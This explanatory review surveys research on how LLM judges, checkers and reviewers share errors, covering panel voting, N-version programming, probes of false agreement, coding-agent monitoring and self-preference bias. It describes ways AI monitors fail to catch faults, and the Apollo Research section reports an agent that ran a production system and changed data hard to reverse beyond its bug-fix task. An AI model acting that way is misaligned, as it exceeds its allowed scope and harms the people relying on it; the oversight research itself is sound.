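The effective number treats all pairs of judges as about equally correlated, and it does not directly give the panel's accuracy. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 40 of 1,000 questions contain a trap that fools every judge, and each judge also gets 60 of the other 960 wrong at random. Each judge is then wrong on 10% of the questions. The correlation between any two judges is 0.375, so nine judges are worth 2.25 votes. A majority vote removes almost all of the random mistakes but leaves the 40 traps, so the panel is wrong 4% of the time.

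That is better than 10%, but still more than 40 times the error rate of nine independent judges. Adding more judges with the same weakness would not reduce the 40 shared errors. The panel would also be unanimous on all of them, so a rule that sends only split votes to a person would catch none.

### What a better way of counting can recover

Majority voting treats every vote as separate evidence. If two judges nearly always vote alike, their shared opinion counts twice, although the second vote adds little. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) accounts for this dependence with a model from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms affect each other's orientation. Here the model has one number for each judge's tendency to vote yes and one for each pair's tendency to vote yes together.

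In the simpler version, the pair numbers are the same whether the right answer is yes or no. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for redundant judges. In the fuller version, the pair numbers depend on the right answer, so the pattern of agreement among the judges is also evidence about that answer.

Approval from two judges can make a draft less likely to be good. Suppose half of all drafts are good, and each judge passes 60% of the good drafts and 40% of the bad ones. The judges object to different things in good drafts, so only 25% of good drafts pass both. But they both tend to miss a common kind of bad draft, so 35% of bad drafts pass both. If the judges were independent, a draft that passed both would have a 69% chance of being good. Its actual chance is 42%, which is lower than the 50% chance before any check and the 60% chance after a pass from one judge.

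Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case with three judges in which two vote for one answer. A method that accounts for how each judge behaves but assumes the judges are independent gives that answer a 97% probability of being right. Accounting for the dependence between them lowers the probability to 4%.

The Ising method estimates the right answers from the votes, so it doesn't need to be given them. It fits the judges' tendencies to those estimates, then revises the estimates and repeats. On a conference poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues report that, compared with voting that assumed the judges were independent, the fuller version raised accuracy from 82% to 91% in judging whether texts were relevant to a query, from 69% to 79% in detecting toxic comments, and from 74% to 80% in assessing summaries.

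Kohli is more pessimistic. Judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes would have been far more accurate than the real panel, and established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of that gap. One method that used the correlations between judges' errors closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Kohli did not try an Ising model, so the two sets of results do not directly conflict. Modelling the dependence probably helps when there are many items to learn from and the judges differ in informative ways.

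Combining the judges' votes cannot fix every shared error. If all the judges accept a false claim, their votes are identical to their votes on a true claim they all accept, so a rule that uses only the votes has to treat both claims alike. Methods for coping with a few bad judges do not solve this either. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that a robust form of averaging tolerates corruption of up to half the panel, but a shared error can affect all of it.

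### The experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers argued about the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 aircraft, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Sweden's railways had a pair of programs around Gothenburg that turned the signals red when their results differed. Some engineers also wanted to test safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating every matching output as correct, so that nobody had to work out the right answers.

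All of this relied on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other.

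Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a single set might have filtered out faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted. Each run produced 241 values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

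Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The students had not copied from each other, and the first common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, one way to test whether three points lie on a straight line is to check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Because the rest of their code differed, the same oversight made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on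 only 37, but the 231 included all 37.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave common misconceptions. If so, an error that has survived one check is more likely than the average error to survive the next.

Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not really used the method in their experiment, that the programs were small and that the testing was inadequate. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a development process meant to make the teams' work as independent as possible, with diversity requirements, communication protocols and isolation rules. On this view, the overlap came from a casual classroom exercise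 and would mostly disappear with proper discipline.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had isolated their programmers in the same way as the critics had, with some of them 3,000 miles apart. The critics' study had counted identical faults in the code but not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Faults that look unrelated can still cause failures on the same input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had also analysed 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own and found that they did not fail independently.

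The reply is convincing about independence, but the same data are fairly encouraging about whether voting is worthwhile. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40, a reduction of some 94%. If the programs had failed independently, as the theory assumes, the vote would have failed on only about one.

Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method where lives were at stake and the required failure rate was extremely low, such as one failure in a billion hours of flight, but they did not claim it was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level.

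Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which can be smaller.

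Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That improvement is smaller than the one in 1986, and much of it is due to one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for individual programs would have been about 173. Voting works well when only one program is unreliable, but 18 of the others failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and many of those 18 failed on exactly the same inputs.

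Both experiments used a single specification, so its particular difficulties could have exaggerated the overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems with twelve models and found the same pattern. Voting among three or five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90% or 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

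## How often different models make the same mistakes

Language models also make many of the same mistakes when they answer questions or judge claims, even if different companies built them. The measured overlap depends on what a study counts. Some studies take only the questions that two models both got wrong and measure how often their wrong answers matched. Others measure how often two models accept the same false claim, which depends much more on how accurate the models are.

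### When both models are wrong

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It uses answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other, called Helm, run by Stanford University (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Overall agreement would have been misleading, since two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right.

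When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Helm questions have three wrong options each, so random guesses among them would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. A checker that solved each question itself and compared its answer with the worker's would therefore expose about 40% of their joint errors on Helm and 58% on Hugging Face. In the remaining cases, the two answers would match, so the check would appear to confirm the worker's wrong answer.

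Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's habits, such as avoiding option D. Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time, while the baseline predicted 27% to 38%. Each pair had only 12 to 15 such questions, so the percentages are rough, and for the most capable Claude model the difference could be due to chance.

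All four models missed the same six questions. On one of them, the answer key gives B and every model chose D. Ding warns that a few questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Good models would all be marked wrong on a question with a wrong key, so some shared errors in these studies are probably not errors.

Kim and colleagues also found that having the same developer raised two models' rate of matching wrong answers by 2 percentage points on Helm and almost 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more than developer on Helm, where the expected rate was over 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. Some pairs are alike for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company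 Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, so a team that paired them for diversity would in effect have used the same model twice. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links the two.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It divides the models' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, that is about 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 19, so their similarity is a little under 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

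Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. Both studies use models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

### Lenient marks for similar models

A judge is too generous to a model that makes the same mistakes it does. In the simplest arrangement, the judge answers the questions itself and grades other models against its own answers. Kim and colleagues tested this setup and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Some judges were especially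 generous to models from their own developer.

Goel and colleagues also tested judges that read the answers they are judging, as most real judges do. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once to answer in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judges marked each free-form answer right or wrong without a reference solution.

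Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and it tended to be lower for larger judges. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

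These results suggest that a judge from another company can also be lenient if it tends to make the same mistakes as the worker. Using any judge other than the model that wrote the answer may therefore not be enough, though people often assume it is. The results do not prove that similarity causes the leniency, since nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

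### What a vote means in "two effective votes"

Kohli's figure of about two votes for a panel of nine is a count of independent votes, calculated with the survey formula. Besides the test of which answer is better, Kohli had the nine models, from seven developers, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Over 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Two similar datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

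Two of the nine judges still could not replace the panel. By the same formula, an average pair is worth only 1.4 votes, and it takes five judges to reach 90% of the panel's value.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The judges gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. A person who reviewed only split decisions would have missed the 29 unanimous errors. The panel was unanimous on 319 items in total, so about 9% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong.

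The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the first dataset and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on the other three. A team can take advantage of this only if it has enough examples with known answers to tell which judge is best.

The nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Their shared errors are therefore unlikely to come only from ambiguous pairs, where an "error" may just mean that a model departed from the majority of a divided crowd. The judges did even worse on the test of which answer is better, which has fixed right answers. Asking them to reason step by step did not help, and on the first dataset it lowered the panel's value to 1.94 votes.

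Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Two models judging the same false claims

Gorbett and colleagues (November 2026) measured false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim, so neither flags it. They used 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, from five families. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about short passages, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews.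 They compared 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models.

Gorbett and colleagues measured each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. The first was the model's output, the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, with no chance to reason first. The second was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the claim is true. They trained two kinds of probe on claims with known answers. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true claims and for false ones, and a logistic probe fits the boundary that best separates the two groups.

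Without adjustment, the models' outputs did very badly, and pairs of models accepted the same false claim 30% of the time. Much of this came from a tendency to answer yes to everything. Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold for counting an output as a yes until the outputs accepted as many claims as the mass-mean probes did. After this change, the outputs of a pair of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for their probes.

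The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' (0.28 and 0.25), so these results don't show that models differ more on the inside than in what they write. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate. The overlap expected by chance alone was 5.4% of false claims for the probes and 9.3% for the outputs, while the extra overlap from correlation was similar, at 3.7% and 4.0%. The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples and the outputs had no such help.

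Probes cut false agreement on popular misconceptions from 21% to 10% but made no difference on simple facts. Even with probes, a second model disagreed with the better model on only about 40% of the better model's errors.

### A test that needs no answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and a team that knew this would have little need for checkers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of this agreement without an answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", and present the two separately. Exactly one is true, so two models that both accept both claims have made the same mistake. The share of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

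The table shows what the test counts when the first claim is the false one.

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | Do both accept the false claim? | Does the test count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | Yes | Yes |
| Both claims | Only the false claim | Yes | No |
| Only the false claim | Only the false claim | Yes | No |
| Only the true claim | Only the true claim | No | No |

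The last two rows look the same without an answer key, because in each, two consistent models accept one claim and reject its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no statistic based on the verdicts alone can distinguish the two rows without an assumption about which claims are true.

In the bus example, if two models had only the research agent's notes, which put energy use at 1.4 kWh per mile, both would accept the claim that the buses use less than 2 kWh per mile and reject the claim that they use more. The true figure is 2.25, so both would be wrong, and the test would not detect the error.

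The test caught 71% to 98% of false agreements between the raw outputs, mainly because models that say yes too readily often accept both claims. Once Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that bias, the share fell to between 30% and 78%, depending on the dataset. For probes, it ranged from 5% to 77%. The test did worst on questions about short passages, where it caught 5% of the false agreements between mass-mean probes. In 73% of all the false agreements between these probes, both accepted only the false claim. Training on both claims of each pair had made the probes consistent, so they rarely contradicted themselves even when they were wrong. The test would therefore be least useful to a team that chose its checkers for their consistency.

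On three of the four datasets that allowed the test, between 8% and 37% of the claims accepted in both models' corrected outputs were false for a typical pair of models. The test alone could guarantee only that the share was at least 2% to 11%. That guarantee also requires that the two claims in each pair can't both be true. If a team generates the opposites automatically and some pairs contain two true claims, the models can rightly accept both, and the minimum is no longer guaranteed.

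### Ranking the claims that both models accept

The test gives a minimum rate but can't identify most of the false claims included in it. To identify them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both models. It takes the claims that both probes accepted and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen false claim ranks above a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

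| Method | Data | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Familiar (trained on the same dataset) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector | New (trained on the other datasets) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Ranking by the less certain probe | No further training | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On familiar data, the detector would save a reviewer a lot of time. If the reviewer checked only the top tenth of its ranking, 31% to 48% of those claims would be false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. For simple facts, that tenth contained 78% of all the false agreements, but 38% when the detector had trained only on other datasets. On popular misconceptions, the detector was hardly better than random selection (40% versus 36%), and for some pairs of models its ranking was worse than guessing.

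The method in the bottom row of the table is more practical for most teams. It scores each claim with both probes and ranks the claim by whichever score is closer to rejection. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and it beat the detector on new data.

Gorbett and colleagues found that a detector that read one model's internal activity worked as well as one that read both models', although they had expected that the two together might reveal something neither showed alone. An accurate probe trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better than either detector, with a score of 0.90. A team with access to a model's internal activity would therefore do better to improve one such probe than to build a special detector for joint errors. Teams that rent a closed model from its developer usually lack this access and can use neither method.

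### A checker from another developer

Bronsdon's pipeline and many others use a checker from a different model family, on the theory that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that it does, to some extent. With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But false agreement hardly changed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

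Two of the five families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. Because they could appear only in cross-family pairs, they made those pairs look worse than they should. Without them, the mass-mean figures were still 9.8% and 8.9%, and the logistic probes gave 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes, the part of false agreement that comes from correlation shrank from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, but the overlap due to chance stayed at about 5%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models have different developers helps very little in predicting how that pair will perform.

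Kohli's panel showed a similar pattern. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's value fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

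The evidence for mixing providers comes mainly from *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions into records of real coding sessions. Sixteen models then scored 2,904 of these records for severity from 1 to 10. Averaging the scores of different models consistently came closer to the reference scores than running one model several times. Two cheap models together often beat a single run of an expensive one, and all the best combinations mixed providers.

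Models differ in how harshly they judge. In one record, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production system and changed data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2 and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. Rerunning a model evens out random variation in its scores but doesn't change its general harshness or leniency. Adding a second model with the opposite tendency can cancel some of that.

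The two results can both be true because Apollo Research measured how far scores were from a reference, while Gorbett and colleagues counted how often both models missed the same thing. Suppose ten sessions all deserve an 8. On nine of them, one judge gives a 6 and the other a 10, and on the last, both give a 2. Each judge is off by 2.4 points on average, but the average of their two scores is off by only 0.6. Averaging greatly reduces the error, but the last session still gets a 2 and is not flagged.

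The studies also differ in what they compare the second provider with. Apollo Research compared it with another run of the same model, which adds very little. In Ding's data, when GPT-4.1 answered the same science question 50 times, at least 80% of the answers were the same in 77% of cases, and the repeated answer was wrong in almost half of those. Gorbett and colleagues compared the second provider with a different model from the same family, which already makes somewhat different mistakes. It is quite possible that a different model from the same family adds more than a rerun, and that a model from another company adds only a little beyond that.

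Apollo Research's design could also hide shared errors. A group of language models produced the reference scores using information about what had gone wrong in each session. The researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand. But if all the models, including those that produced the reference scores, underrate some kind of failure, the study would count their low scores as correct.

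A team that wants diverse models may do better to measure diversity than to rely on company names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measure it with file compression, because texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers and measured how much structure each pair of models' answers shared, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs that shared less structure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests, though the link was modest.

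Tieman and Markou then picked the most diverse teams of five models and had them vote. These teams gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, while other teams of similar accuracy gave 12.7, a reduction of about one wrong answer in ten. Choosing the models this way requires no answer key. But when four of the five models had to agree, the diverse teams mostly just left more questions unanswered.

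### Fixed questions and real answers

Most of these studies have models answer or judge the same fixed questions without seeing each other's work. In a pipeline, the checker reads what the worker wrote, and a fluent explanation might lead it to accept a claim it would otherwise have rejected. Gorbett and colleagues did not test that setting, but they note that errors may correlate more there. Goel and colleagues' setup was closer to a pipeline, since their judge models read other models' answers.

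Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check each other's solutions to nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often accepted solutions were right than solutions overall. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked those of their own family, and largest when they checked those of other families. Across families, checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would write.

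This result supports using a checker from a different family more strongly than the results on fixed claims do. In Gorbett and colleagues' study of fixed claims, sharing a family can matter only because the two models have similar gaps in their knowledge. When a model checks another's solution, it may also favor familiar reasoning, which is less likely if the two come from different families. Results on fixed claims may therefore understate the benefit of using a checker from another family.

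But two things complicate the comparison in Lu and colleagues' study. They count Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so "another family" does not always mean another developer. Strong models also make fewer errors, which limits how much they can gain from checking their own work, and the errors they do make may be hard for any checker to spot.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each judged every wrong answer that any of the six had given. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general and how convincing each model's wrong answers were to the others, the study found that all six were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This is good evidence against letting a model approve its own work, but it doesn't establish how much better a model from another company is than a different model from the same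 company. Studies such as *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) look at reviews of finished work, which are closer to what pipelines do.

In Lu and colleagues' study, too, the gains from checking depended on the task. They were largest in mathematics and in logic puzzles such as Sudoku, where a solution is much easier to test than to find. They were smaller on questions of fact, because a checker that has to recall the answer needs the same knowledge as the worker. A second model is therefore likely to help much less with checking a figure such as the electricity use of a bus, unless it can look the figure up.

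## What a second reviewer catches, and what it should be shown

A checking agent often works as a reviewer, reading a finished document or program and listing the faults it finds. Its results depend on which model it is and on what the team shows it. A reviewer may see the conversation in which the worker wrote the text, the verdicts of earlier reviewers, the user's original request, or the worker's account of how it checked the result. Some of this material helps the reviewer find faults, and some makes them harder to see.

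### Four ways to separate the reviewer from the worker

The easiest way to separate the reviewer from the worker is to start a new session that contains only the finished work. The reviewer can then be the same model as the worker. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) argues that the original conversation anchors a model to its earlier decisions, so that it justifies them when it should be checking them.

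The best evidence for such an effect comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. When the models rated fixes in a new conversation, they rated a working fix above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they gave the rating in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 89% when they wrote the fix and the rating in one reply. Merely telling a model that it had written something made little difference. Song also cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when a user presented them. The rate of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%.

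A fresh session doesn't change the model's training, so gaps in its knowledge remain. Using a different model only partly fills those gaps, as the results on fixed questions showed. It is also meant to remove any bias a model has toward its own text.

A team can also hide earlier verdicts. A reviewer that reads another reviewer's approval may agree with it, and a reviewer told to look again may pad its list with weak findings. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* summarises earlier work in which a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. In a small pilot, agents that could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them.

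Finally, a team can withhold the original request from the reviewer, which might otherwise just check off the request's items and miss a contradiction it never mentioned. The drawback is that the reviewer then cannot notice that the user asked for something else.

### Asking a model to correct itself

Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried. Reviewing an answer without new information can introduce errors as well as fix them.

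Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the net effect as a formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · h

Here a is the model's accuracy before revision, r is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and h is the share of right answers it spoils. Suppose a model repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones. If it starts at 50% accuracy, it gains 13 percentage points. If it starts at 90%, it loses 0.6 points, because it has many more right answers to spoil. A reviser that makes a weak worker more accurate can therefore lower the accuracy of a strong one.

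Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. A net gain can hide many new errors. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on arithmetic by repairing 381 answers, but it also spoiled 44, or 19% of the answers it had originally got right. On reading comprehension, all five wordings of the instruction that Zhang tried lowered average accuracy, and pushing models harder to change their answers spoiled more right answers than it repaired wrong ones.

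Other results are more favourable. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a second pass on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games, and most of the scores went up. The gains were largest on puzzles that ask for values that make a logical formula true, which are hard to find but easy to test. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65% on these puzzles, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than about 2% of them, compared with up to 13% on some of the reasoning questions. Across one set of reasoning tasks, models gained more where answers were easier to verify.

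So the 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule, although it still describes tasks in which a model has no good way to test its answer. Recent models also do some self-checking unprompted. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the outputs from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. A separate self-review adds less if the model has already checked its work while writing.

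### Do models favour their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. They took this as early evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

Later work has questioned how much of this is favouritism. A judge that picks its own wrong answer may instead find the question too hard to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations using questions that the judge had answered worse than a rival model. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from a third model and asked the judge to compare again. If the judge picks the third model's answer as often as it picked its own, it isn't favouring itself.

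They applied this test to four earlier studies. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being better, but it gave other models' wrong answers an even higher chance. Some self-preference remained after the swap, including about half of what Google's Gemma 2 9B had shown on a test of general helpfulness.

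*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested AI judges on objective criteria, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a particular test. Most judges were still more likely to wrongly pass failing code if they had written it than if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, although it judged 97% of the tests correctly and rarely passed failing code at all. Code that GPT-5 gets wrong probably also contains mistakes that GPT-5 finds hard to see, but Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained when they controlled for difficulty. On the text criteria, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

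When a model passes its own mistakes, the choice of a replacement reviewer depends on the cause. If the model favours its own text, any competent unrelated model should do better. If it can't detect the mistakes, the new reviewer needs knowledge that the worker lacks.

### Song's test of ten kinds of review

Song compared the separations directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, published in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 test pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It also planted 150 errors, one of each of five types in every piece. The types included wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Ten kinds of review each covered all 30 pieces three times, making 900 sessions in all.

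A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords. The table shows the averages. F1 combines the other two measures, so it is high only if a reviewer finds many of the planted errors and reports little else.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
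| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass | Original conversation and its first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | Request and work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | Work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
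| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

Song compared the other setups with the fresh Claude session that saw only the work. Only the second pass in the original conversation differed significantly, and it did worse. The four Claude rows come from Song's earlier study, *Cross-Context Review*. That study first reported that a fresh session also beat a single review in the original conversation, but Song later withdrew that conclusion because the advantage came from the first of three runs.

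This is a weaker result for fresh sessions than Khullar and colleagues obtained, possibly because Claude planted the errors in separate sessions after the work was finished. In the original conversation, it was not defending mistakes it had made there. The experiment may understate the value of both a fresh session and a different model, because neither had to catch the worker's natural mistakes.

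For the main result, Song counted the errors that at least one of two reviewers found when both saw only the work. Two fresh Claude reviews found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 22 points).

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Neither found another 65. If their successes had been unrelated, that number would have been only about 54, so the two models share some weaknesses, though they differ in others.

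Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete records, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside model, scored no higher than Claude did in its original conversation. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair as a third reviewer caught only two more errors.

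Which reviewer did best also seemed to depend on the kind of work. Every outside model beat every Claude review on the tutorials, while the fresh Claude session scored highest on code. Song did not test these differences for significance. Withholding the request raised the two Gemini models' scores by 2 to 3 points and had no effect on GPT-5.4's. This pattern changed when Song counted failed sessions as reviews with no findings.

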